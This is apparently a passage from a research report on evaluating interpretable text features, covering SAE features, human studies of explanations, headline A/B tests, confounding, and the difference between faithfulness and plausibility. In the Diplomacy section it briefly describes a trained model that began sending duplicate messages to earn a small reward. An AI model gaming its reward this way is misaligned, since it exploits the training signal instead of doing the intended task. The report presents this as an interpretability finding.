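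Interviews give more detail than ratings. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) had five PhD students examine a classifier of news articles with a tool called SAEfarer. The tool can rank SAE features by how often the classifier is wrong on the articles that activate them. After 30 minutes, the students said they liked the tool, but some doubted the quality of the SAE. Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not respond as expected when the students typed in test sentences. One cause may be that the tool displayed only short snippets, while words outside a snippet can affect the activation. The developers can use these comments to decide what to fix, but the comments do not show that the students found more of the classifier's faults than they would have by reading a list of misclassified articles.

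### Comparing features with people's own reasons

In part of the Community Alignment dataset, annotators wrote why they preferred one chatbot answer to another. WIMHF does not use these comments, so they provide an independent check. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs of answers and had a language model judge whether any of the four features active on a pair matched the annotator's reason. It found a match for 60.4 percent of the reasons. When they substituted four random inactive features, it found a match for 33.3 percent.

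The second figure shows how easily a broad description can match a short comment. If each of the four features independently has the same chance p of matching, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Applying this formula to the two figures gives a p of about 21 percent for active features and 10 percent for inactive ones. An active feature is about twice as likely to match as an inactive one, but most active features still do not match the stated reason. The language model's errors affect both figures, and comparing them removes only the errors that are equally common in each.

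The result is good evidence that the SAE finds differences people notice. However, a match does not mean that the feature influenced the choice, because an annotator explaining a choice will naturally mention some visible difference between the answers.

People's accounts of their own reasons are often wrong, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and on 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the two answers after the participant had chosen. Some participants who missed the swap gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, or offered only vague praise. A feature can therefore match an annotator's written reason even if that reason played no part in the decision.

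### Disabling the bad features of a classifier

In an early set of experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (*FIND*, 2020) tested whether people could improve a model by judging its features. They trained small neural networks to classify texts. Each network had 30 features that respond to phrases of two to four words. They displayed each feature as a word cloud, with the phrases that activate it most shown largest. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

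Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each cloud and said which class it suggested, if any. If the network used the feature as evidence for a different class, the researchers could disable that feature by setting its weights in the final layer to zero. They then retrained that layer on the original data.

The researchers ran a feasibility study to check whether the workers could tell good features from bad ones. They trained the networks on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. They then sorted each network's features by the workers' scores and disabled them ten at a time. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten best-rated features reduced performance more than disabling the middle ten, and disabling the ten worst-rated slightly improved it. On product reviews, even the worst-rated features were slightly useful.

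The next experiment was meant to reduce gender bias. Networks that distinguish surgeons from nurses by their biographies tend to use gender as a clue, so they misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers instructed workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either job, then disabled about 11 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers. On the study's measure, the gap between the sexes fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

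The same procedure gave worse results for networks that detect abusive messages. Workers had kept features for phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive but also mention women. The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most measures of bias, but it lowered F1 by 4 percent on one dataset and 1 percent on another. People can only keep or remove a whole feature, so they have no good option when it combines a good clue with a bad one.

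The last experiment tested the networks on texts unlike their training data. Networks trained to separate Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned to treat people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, as signs of atheism. Disabling about 14 features lowered F1 on the newsgroup posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on religious and atheist web pages from 0.731 to 0.799. Networks trained on clothing reviews improved less. Workers rejected only six of their features, including one for "my … year old", a phrase that is common in positive reviews but doesn't make them positive.

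These results suggest that people can supply knowledge missing from the training data, such as that the name Keith doesn't indicate a person's religion. However, the experiments compared the debugged networks with their original versions, not with networks that had lost the same number of random features, so part of the improvement on unfamiliar texts could come from having fewer features. The method also takes more work as models grow. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that BERT has 768 features at the same stage. SAEs can have many thousands.

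### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output. Simulation studies measure how much an explanation improves these predictions. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new text. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, the classifier's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the text.

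Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions. One classifier judged whether movie reviews were positive, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** lists the words or details with the most influence on an output, with a weight for each.
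- **Anchor** gives a rule that nearly always produces the same output.
- **Prototype** displays the stored example that the classifier considers most similar.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of small edits that would change the output.
- **Composite** combines all four.

For the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same cases again. The examples had to be separate from the test cases because a LIME explanation includes the classifier's output, which would reveal the answer. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so students could not do well just by judging the reviews themselves.

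The table combines the results of both tests. Changes are in percentage points. Ratings are students' answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to whether an explanation showed why the classifier made its decision.

| Explanation | Change on reviews | Rating on reviews | Change on personal details | Rating on personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.8 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.9 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
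| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Students predicted about 63 percent of the outputs on reviews correctly before seeing explanations, and no explanation raised this significantly. With margins of error of 9 to 13 points, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. LIME's improvement on personal details was significant, as was Prototype's improvement of 9.5 points when the researchers pooled the counterfactual tests on both kinds of data. But with 20 such comparisons, one of these results could easily be due to chance.

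An accurate explanation may not help people predict a classifier's output. In one failure, the classifier had judged a review beginning "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor's rule was that reviews with the word "bittersweet" are positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", and the output changed. The rule does not apply to reviews without "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict the change.

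The ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped. For individual answers on reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. A weak relationship is still possible, but the result gives little reason to use ratings in place of a test.

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. A language model that can already tell whether a review is positive may predict a classifier's output without using the explanation, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

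### Answering questions about a collection

Analysts often want to learn what a large collection of texts contains rather than predict a label. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tested four tools for this with 120 people. Half worked with summaries of bills from the US Congress, and half with 2,000 science-fiction plots that a language model had written around known themes. Participants answered broad questions, such as what American governments commonly do to manage land use, first from their own knowledge and then again with one of the tools and a search box. Other people judged which of two answers was better, and the researchers used these judgments to rank the tools.

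One tool showed word lists from latent Dirichlet allocation. TopicGPT and LLooM used language models to write the topics. In the fourth tool, BASS, a language model suggested topics for individual documents, and the participant accepted or changed them. After about 50 documents, BASS could sort the rest automatically.

Tools based on language models led to better answers on average than the word lists. But on specialised material, the automatic topics were often too general to teach people much. For example, TopicGPT produced only four topics for the science-fiction plots. Letting participants supervise the topics improved the results but took more of their time, and some of the improvement may come from their reading 50 documents closely. All the participants had topics of some kind and a search box, so the study compares the tools but does not show how much topics add to a search.

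### Judging texts with written hypotheses

Language models can also propose features that people use as advice. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extended HypoGeniC to draw on published research as well as labelled examples. They recruited 60 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to judge 14 texts with or without three of the resulting hypotheses. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

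| Task | Accuracy without hypotheses | Accuracy with hypotheses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person or an AI write this story? | 58.9% | 73.1% | 0.01 |
| Is this hotel review genuine or fake? | 57.1% | 64.6% | 0.04 |

This is about two more correct answers out of 14 on the stories and one more on the reviews. The most popular hypothesis for the stories, which participants used for 45 percent of their judgments, was that human writing is more conversational, while AI writing is more formal and has few idioms. Everyone who was given hypotheses called them helpful on both tasks, even though the benefit was twice as large on the stories as on the reviews.

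Random assignment makes this some of the clearest evidence that features proposed by a language model can help people. But the three hypotheses were not typical, because the researchers chose them partly by how much a language model's accuracy dropped without them and partly by their own judgment. The control group received no advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the hypotheses were better than ordinary tips. A third group given plausible but untested advice would have allowed that comparison.

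A more recent experiment on recognising AI writing found smaller benefits. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people who saw only the text were right 50.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Five kinds of explanation from a language model raised this to between 51.2 and 55.2 percent. The explanations helped people recognise human writing, but accuracy on AI writing stayed at or below 50 percent with all five. A sixth kind, from a model trained on records of people's decisions, worked better.

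The researchers also gave the participants' task to a language model. The model was right 76.4 percent of the time with explanations that left people close to chance, probably because it could already recognise AI writing. Testing the explanations only on the model would have badly overestimated how much they help people.

### Testing SAE features on a practical task

Controlled tests of SAE features are rarer. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned working editors, survey coders or auditors to do their usual task with or without SAE features. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They describe their study as the first to test with people whether SAE features are useful for a practical task.

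They had trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and wanted to know how its behaviour changed during training. They ran the game records through a ready-made SAE and looked for features whose activations rose or fell as training progressed. A language model then grouped similar features into "meta-features", such as "Imperial Roleplay", in which the player adopts royal titles. For comparison, they had language models summarise the records and propose hypotheses directly.

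Three developers of the training system rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. In a second study, 32 volunteers saw pairs of short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and guessed which came later. Each volunteer judged five pairs without help, then the same five with a hypothesis such as "increases with training: aggression".

| Source of hypotheses | Developers' "helpful" ratings | Developers' "interpretable" ratings | Hypotheses with which volunteers beat the baseline |
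|---|---|---|---|
| Language model summaries | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |
| SAE meta-features | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | Not tested |

Hypotheses from summaries had the highest ratings but did worst in the practical test. Volunteers were right about 48 percent of the time without a hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses, accuracy was about 9 points higher with SAE meta-features and 17 points lower with hypotheses from summaries. Accuracy for individual hypotheses ranged from 0 percent with "Decreasing Tool Friction", which came from the summaries, to 100 percent with the meta-feature "Spheres of Sovereignty", which is about dividing the map into zones of influence.

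A hypothesis can be true of the whole training run and still mislead people about a particular pair of excerpts. If foreign languages become more common during training but appear in few excerpts, the hypothesis doesn't help with most pairs, and it suggests the wrong answer when the early excerpt happens to contain some. Yan and colleagues report that several pairs for "Foreign Language Diplomacy" had no examples of the behaviour, and accuracy with this hypothesis was only 20 percent. Hypotheses from summaries, such as "Increasing Risk Tolerance", are even harder to apply because they describe strategy over a whole game, and a game record runs to about 50,000 tokens while each excerpt had 250.

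The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. The 277 responses were spread over 18 hypotheses and two conditions, which leaves about eight for each hypothesis in each condition. Someone guessing on eight questions has a 93 percent chance of getting between two and six right, so any accuracy from 25 to 75 percent could easily be luck. The reported changes are also all measured from the same baseline of 48 percent, although some sets of pairs may have been easier than others. The results vary more across hypotheses than guessing would produce, but this could partly reflect differences in difficulty between the sets.

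Language models again benefited more consistently than people. On the same kind of question, 26 of 29 SAE meta-features significantly improved the models' accuracy, while only 7 of 12 improved people's accuracy by any amount.

Picking the later of two excerpts may also be a poor test of what an engineer would do with these features. Yan and colleagues noticed from one feature that the model had begun to send duplicate messages, which earned it a small reward. They then looked further and found that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The feature gave them a useful lead to follow across thousands of game records, even though it might not have helped anyone judge a single excerpt.

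## Testing whether a feature changes how readers respond

A feature predicts clicks if headlines that have it tend to get more or fewer clicks than other headlines. It causes the difference if adding the feature to a headline, with everything else unchanged, alters how many readers click. An editor can use a predictive feature to guess which of two finished headlines will win. To decide how to write the next one, she needs to know the feature's effect:

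effect = average response to texts with the feature − average response to the same texts without it

An experiment shows a version of a text with the feature to one random group of readers and a version without it to another, because reading one version can affect how a person responds to the other. HypotheSAEs' results do not measure the effect of asking a question in a headline, because headlines that ask one may also be vaguer or less surprising than others.

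### What Upworthy randomised

Upworthy's tests come close to the experiment an editor needs. When a browser requested a page, the website picked one version of a story's preview at random. The archive by Matias and colleagues covers 32,487 tests, with 538 million assignments and 8.2 million clicks. Random assignment makes the groups of readers alike on average, so apart from chance, the version causes any difference in click rates within a test. Comparisons between tests are less reliable because the audiences may have differed. Upworthy's staff believed that the audience could change from day to day, for example when a popular article about a celebrity attracted that person's fans.

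However, Upworthy randomised whole versions rather than features. A test of the two captions about Zach Wahls's family could show which one gets more clicks, but not whether the reason is the missing name, the mention of a baby or the withheld ending. Versions could also differ in their image and excerpt, so a test isolates the headline's effect only when both versions share the same image and excerpt.

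Averaging over thousands of tests does not isolate a feature's effect if writers tend to change other features along with it. In *Words That Matter*, Lemaire, Yin and Netzer call this the main obstacle to measuring the effects of words in real settings. An analyst can measure many differences between headlines, as Banerjee and Urminsky did for thousands of Upworthy's tests, and include them all in one regression. The regression adjusts for those differences but not for unmeasured ones.

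Comparing versions within a test is still much better than comparing headlines of different stories. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compares correlational and experimental estimates for 50 properties of language, using 7,797 Upworthy tests and 153,787 tests from 398 news outlets. The two kinds of estimate had opposite signs 20 to 50 percent of the time. Correlations underestimated effects in one dataset and overestimated them in the other, so no simple correction would work for both.

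For part of the archive, even the assignment of whole versions was probably not random. In a correction, the archive's creators report likely problems with 7,004 tests, or 22 percent of the archive, run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The most likely explanation, according to Matias (2024), is that a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, saved one version and showed it to everyone until the copy expired, then did the same with the next version. If one version ran in the morning and another in the evening, a difference between morning and evening readers could look like an effect of the headline.

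Seven teams had published causal research based on the archive. They repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. As Matias points out, a result based on more than 25,000 tests would be hard to overturn with a few thousand more. Researchers studying a rare feature have fewer tests to rely on, so they have more reason to exclude the suspect ones, which the archive now marks.

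Upworthy sometimes put the preview at the bottom of a page, where many of the assigned readers never saw it, so the recorded effects are smaller than the effects on those who saw it. Editors also watched the results and decided when to stop each test. If they tended to stop when one version was ahead, its recorded lead is larger than its true lead.

### Testing a single feature

To test a feature as a treatment, a researcher writes versions of a text that differ only in that feature. Here is a hypothetical example for "asks the reader a question":

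1. **Write two versions.** An editor starts with "Why Did This School Throw Out Its Lunch Menu?" and "This School Threw Out Its Lunch Menu".
2. **Check them with raters.** Ten people who don't know the purpose of the study mark both headlines for several features. Nine say that the question holds back the reason for the school's decision, but only three say this of the statement. The editor changes the statement to "Here's Why This School Threw Out Its Lunch Menu". The raters now mark the two headlines alike on everything except the question.
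3. **Assign readers at random.** Each headline goes to 100,000 readers.
4. **Measure the response.** The question gets 1,350 clicks and the statement 1,500.

The click rates are 1.35 and 1.50 percent, so the question lowers the rate by 0.15 percentage points, a tenth of its value. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.0135 × 0.9865 / 100,000 + 0.0150 × 0.9850 / 100,000) = 0.00053

or 0.053 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a drop of 0.05 points to a drop of 0.25.

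Without the rating step, the first pair of headlines would have tested two features at once. But raters can detect only the changes they are asked about, and they have to agree on what the descriptions mean.

The experiment needs many readers because clicks are rare. Upworthy's average click rate was about 1.5 percent. A researcher needs about 98,000 readers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 1.50 to 1.35 percent. The average Upworthy version had about 3,600 readers, so reaching that total would take about 28 tests of that size. Using 28 stories is also better than using one, because a question may help one story and hurt another. If the effect varies a lot between stories, the researcher needs more stories.

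Some features are much easier to isolate than others. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) lists automatically generated hypotheses about headlines. One is that headlines with a contraction or colloquial phrase are more engaging. An editor can easily change "do not" to "don't". Another is that "narrative elements", such as characters and conflict, attract clicks. Adding a conflict to a headline changes what it is about, so the researcher would need to test several wordings to check that the effect doesn't come from one particular wording.

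Researchers can also test a feature in both real-world trials and controlled experiments. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) reports that Todd Rogers, Hillary Shulman and David Markowitz found that headlines with common, short words attracted more engagement in both. Real-world trials show how people respond when they are choosing what to read, and controlled experiments let researchers control more of what differs between the headlines, so a result that appears in both is more convincing.

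### Finding influential phrases with a convolutional network

A researcher who writes the versions must already have a feature in mind. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, look for candidates in texts whose outcomes are known. A convolutional network slides a set of filters along each text. Each filter gives every phrase of a fixed length, such as five tokens, a score between 0 and 1:

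a = sigmoid(W · p + b)

Here p contains the embeddings of the phrase's tokens, and W and b are weights that the filter learns. A text's value on the feature is its highest score for any phrase, and a final layer predicts the outcome from these values. Training penalises filters with similar scores, which makes them less likely to learn the same pattern. The researcher then reads the phrases with the highest scores and describes what they have in common.

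Ayers and colleagues train the network on one part of the data, then use the rest to estimate effects by regressing the outcome on the filters' values. Those estimates are causal only under strong assumptions. Texts must be randomly assigned, and each person's response must depend only on the text they receive. All combinations of features must be possible, and no feature may be an exact combination of others. Anything else that influences the response, including properties of the text that the network did not capture, must be unrelated to the discovered features. This last assumption is especially hard to check, so they recommend testing the features in a controlled experiment where possible.

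They tried the method on two datasets, neither of which comes from an experiment on readers. The first contains 28,386 posts about COVID-19 from the Chinese social network Weibo. The outcome is whether an automatic review service from Baidu flagged the post for containing a blacklisted phrase. The second contains complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 5,136 that received a timely response from the company concerned and 1,712 that did not. In the table, an effect of 0.23 means that the probability of the outcome is 23 percentage points higher when the filter's value is 1 than when it is 0.

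| Outcome | What the filter responds to | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post flagged | "Wuhan virus" | +0.23 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Post flagged | Profiting from national disasters | +0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Post flagged | Provincial party secretaries | +0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Timely response | Banking processes | +0.32 | 0.22 to 0.43 |
| Timely response | Phone calls and voicemails | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
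| Timely response | Contractions | −0.09 | −0.20 to 0.02 |

The Weibo data are a good test of discovery because Baidu's service also returns the phrases that caused each post to be flagged. The network classified 87 percent of new posts correctly, and its filters identified five of the commonly censored phrases. A topic model produced no clear match for any of the most common ones, and a regression on words and short phrases found three. The estimated effect sizes are less reliable. A blacklisted phrase is enough to flag a post, so its true effect on an otherwise acceptable post should be close to 1. The estimates are much lower, probably in part because several filters respond to the same phrase and the regression divides the effect among them.

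Without random assignment, the evidence can be weak, as it is for the complaints. The network made correct predictions for 76 percent of new complaints, but always predicting a timely response would be correct for about 75 percent if the test data had the same mix of timely and late responses. One of the network's filters responds to payday loans, which seem to go with late responses. Payday lenders may be slow to answer, in which case a customer could not get a faster reply by leaving out the words "payday loan". Ayers and colleagues think their assumptions probably don't hold here and treat the results as ideas for experiments. For example, if mentioning dates seemed to matter, a researcher could write two complaints that differ only in whether they include dates.

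### Testing a language model's hypotheses on new data

In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) combined a language model, machine learning and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses about what makes a headline engaging. They started with more than 60,000 headlines from over 32,000 A/B tests, which randomly assign readers to different versions, as Upworthy's did. They then tested some of the hypotheses on separate datasets of 1,600 A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

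Describing physical reactions significantly increased engagement, while focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour significantly decreased it. A third hypothesis was that references to multimedia, such as videos and GIFs, would affect engagement. They did in both datasets, but in opposite directions.

Success on new data shows that the hypotheses capture more than chance patterns in the original headlines. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if an editor changed only one feature, because finished headlines can differ in other ways too. The multimedia result also shows that an effect found on one website may not hold on another.

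### Confounding and sign reversal

A confounder is related to both the feature and the response, so it can create a difference in response between texts with and without the feature even if the feature has no effect. In a sign reversal, the feature is associated with a higher response in one group and a lower response in another. The table illustrates both problems using invented click rates for 200 headlines, half about politics and half about health.

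| Feature | Stories | With the feature | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | Politics | 80 headlines, 1.0% | 20 headlines, 1.0% | 0 |
| Asks a question | Health | 20 headlines, 2.0% | 80 headlines, 2.0% | 0 |
| Asks a question | All | 100 headlines, 1.2% | 100 headlines, 1.8% | −0.6 |
| Mentions a video | Politics | 50 headlines, 1.2% | 50 headlines, 0.8% | +0.4 |
| Mentions a video | Health | 50 headlines, 1.8% | 50 headlines, 2.2% | −0.4 |
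| Mentions a video | All | 100 headlines, 1.5% | 100 headlines, 1.5% | 0 |

Questions make no difference to clicks within either subject. They appear to lower clicks overall only because most of them are in political headlines, which get fewer clicks. Mentioning a video makes a difference in both subjects, but the differences cancel out in the total. A method that selects features by their overall differences would therefore choose questions and miss video mentions.

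Real texts have similar problems. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites a study in which language about national parks predicted a politician's party. The parks are not a partisan issue, but public land is unevenly distributed across the states.

### Selecting features within groups

Xu and colleagues extend HypotheSAEs so that a researcher can specify covariates, known properties of the texts such as their subject or date. They keep the SAE and the descriptions as they are and change only how the method selects features. Their first way of doing this subtracts group averages. If g is the group to which text i belongs, the method replaces each activation z and outcome y with its difference from that group's average:

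z̃ᵢ = zᵢ − z̄(g)

ỹᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ(g)

It then selects features with an L1 regression as before, but gives texts from small groups more weight so that each group counts about equally. In the invented example, political headlines average 1.0 percent and health headlines 2.0 percent. After these averages are subtracted, headlines with and without questions both average zero, so the false effect disappears. But the two differences for videos still cancel out.

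The other method adds interactions, which allow a feature to have a different coefficient in each group. With one covariate C, equal to 1 for politics and 0 for health, the regression for a single feature z is

prediction = intercept + βz + δC + γzC

For mentions of a video, β is −0.4, which is the difference for health stories. Adding γ, which is +0.8, gives a difference of +0.4 for politics. The L1 penalty would shrink these numbers somewhat. The method ranks features by the larger of β and γ, ignoring their signs, so it would select this one.

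Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills, using two collections with known differences. In one test, the relevant differences were in social policy, a subject that was rare in one of the collections. In the other, the two collections swapped their typical topics in 2011. The table gives the average F1 between the marks for the descriptions found and the marks for the correct descriptions.

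| Method | Rare subject | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L1 regression | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Group averages subtracted, small groups weighted up | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Interactions | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Descriptions written from correct examples | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Each method helped only with the problem it was designed for. Adding interactions multiplies the number of coefficients, and few texts from a rare group activate a given feature, so the estimates are noisy. The researcher therefore has to judge whether a reversal is plausible. Showing a language model the covariates and sample texts did not solve the first problem, with an F1 of only 0.08.

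The researchers also applied the weighted method to two real datasets. For the congressional speeches, the covariate was whether a speech discussed policy or procedure. For transcripts of mathematics lessons, the outcome was how well teachers helped pupils with their errors, and the covariate was how much they managed behaviour. Ordinary selection produced features such as using "management language to enforce compliance". The weighted method instead identified having pupils explain concepts to one another in small groups.

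Two experts per dataset rated how helpful each description was, from 1 to 5. Descriptions found only by the new method averaged 3.10, compared with 2.50 for those found only by ordinary selection. Each average covers five descriptions and ten ratings, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The results for Congress also still included some procedural features.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not show that a correlation is causal. It can adjust for a story's subject if the researcher provides that information, but it cannot detect that the time of day also mattered.

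### Why discovery and testing need separate data

A feature chosen because it predicts clicks in one set of texts will appear to predict them better in those texts than in new ones. Suppose a researcher has 288 features, none of which is related to clicks. At the usual 5 percent level, about 14 will appear significant by chance. If she retests the 20 strongest on the same texts, those 14 will be significant again, but on new texts she should expect only one of the 20 to be significant.

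Researchers may want to avoid even one false positive. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Movva and colleagues did for their headline features, keeps that chance to at most 5 percent.

The Upworthy archive makes this separation easier because its creators divided it into exploratory and confirmatory datasets, each a random sample balanced by week. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) formed hypotheses from earlier research and an exploratory part of the data. They published these hypotheses before testing them on a much larger part, which prevented them from changing the hypotheses to fit the results. In 24,333 pairs of headlines, they found that singular pronouns such as "I" and "she" increased clicks, while "we" decreased them.

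A study with only a few hundred texts may be too small to split into one set for choosing features and another for testing them. Carlson avoids the split by taking features from an SAE trained on other texts and testing all of them, so the study's own data play no part in choosing features. Running so many tests requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Without one, if 100 of 10,000 features had a real effect and the tests found them all, 83 percent of the findings at the 5 percent level would be false.

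Some of the studies Carlson considers have an advantage over headline tests because the text is the participants' response rather than the treatment. For example, researchers give some people, chosen at random, a piece of information and ask everyone to write down their thoughts. If a feature appears more often in one group's answers than in the other's, that difference is an effect of the information, even if the answers differ in many other ways.

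New headline data protect against chance findings but not against confounding. The false effect of questions in the invented table would reappear in another 200 headlines with the same mix of subjects. To rule out confounding, a researcher has to run an experiment that changes only the feature. Testing 20 features, with a significance threshold of 0.0025 for each, would take about 186,000 readers per version instead of the 98,000 needed to test one, so it makes sense to use existing data first to choose which features to test.

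## What makes an explanation useful, and where the criteria conflict

Researchers test features in many ways, and their tests answer six different questions:

1. **Does the description fit the feature?** This is fidelity.
2. **Does the model rely on the feature?** Researchers remove the feature and measure how the model's output changes.
3. **Can other people apply the description?** Several raters mark the same texts independently.
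4. **Does the feature add anything to the target variable?** A feature with label leakage does not.
5. **Is it new to an expert?** Expert ratings give a rough idea.
6. **Does it help someone act?** People do a task with the feature and without it.

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to another, so researchers have to decide which questions matter for their purpose and how realistic a test they need.

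*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work. For example, editors write headlines with and without a list of features. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, such as finding the intruder in a set. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a measurable substitute, such as a detection score. Each level is cheaper than the one before it but further from actual use. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the substitute. Most published scores for SAE features are functionally grounded.

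### Faithful and plausible explanations

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg also distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because it has spelling mistakes, but the explanation offered is that the applicant "shows poor financial planning". A bank employee may find this convincing, even though it is not why the model rejected the application. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people do not know what the model did.

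Faithfulness also differs from fidelity, because a description can match a feature's activations perfectly even if the model never uses that feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ask for separate evidence on what a feature means, whether the model uses it and whether it is useful.

Even a successful edit may not reveal how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's answer by editing one direction in its internal state. Part of that direction correlated with the concept but had no effect on the output. The other part affected the output but was normally inactive. By connecting the two, the edit changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. Conversely, removing a feature that a model normally uses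 may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer.

### Two features that fail in different ways

TBM's concept "mention of athlete or sports team" predicts whether an article is sports news. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used very different features in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-written from human-written texts and trained SAEs on its internal states. A language model described each feature. They scored each description by how well it predicted the strength of the feature's activations, discarded features with low scores, and fitted a logistic regression to the rest.

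In the strictest version, which required a score above 0.85, "the preposition on" was one of the strongest signs of AI writing. On average, this feature added 0.86 to the log-odds that a text was AI-written, which multiplied the odds by 2.4. That would raise a 50 percent probability to about 70 percent.

| Question | "Mention of athlete or sports team" | "The preposition on" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description fit? | Yes, because it defines the feature | Score of 0.855, but probably incomplete |
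| Does the model rely on it? | Yes, the classifier has only two concepts | Yes, it adds 0.86 to the log-odds |
| Can others apply it? | Not tested with people | Easily, by searching for the word |
| Does it add to the target variable? | Very little, with a correlation of 0.94 | Yes |
| Is it new to an expert? | No | Probably, but hard to make sense of |
| Does it help someone act? | Hardly | Perhaps a developer checking the detector |

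The third answer for the sports concept is less obvious than it may seem. When Wang and colleagues, who developed LFD, had two language models apply TBM's concepts, none of the concepts reached the kappa of 0.70 that they require of their own features, although they write that features restating the target variable are easy to apply. The word "mention" may be part of the difficulty, since an article about a football club's share price also mentions a sports team.

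The description "the preposition on" has a more serious problem, because almost every English text of any length contains "on". A person checking for it would mark nearly every text as containing it, whoever the writer was. The useful information must be in which uses of the word activate the feature, or how strongly, and the description covers neither. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched the activations almost perfectly, while the others also matched text on which the feature was inactive.

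The same detector has two features for "such as". One, described as "the phrase such as", adds 0.49 to the log-odds of AI writing. The other, "the phrase such as used to introduce examples", subtracts 1.23. They come from different layers of the model and presumably respond to different uses. But a reader could not tell from the descriptions which one applies to a given sentence, so a student accused of using AI could not check the detector's verdict.

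While selecting features by accuracy favours the sports concept, selecting them by description score favours features like "on", because single words and punctuation marks are easy to describe. Requiring good descriptions can also lower accuracy. On one collection of unfamiliar texts, a classifier built on ready-made SAEs had an F1 of 0.89 with all its features and 0.81 with only those whose descriptions scored above 0.7. The same filter made no difference with SAEs that Dugan and colleagues had trained further on texts from the task.

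### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If the criteria usually went together, researchers could use the easiest one to measure and infer the others. The largest direct test of this is *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), in which Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. They then compared each SAE's interpretability with how well its features could steer the model, meaning change what it writes.

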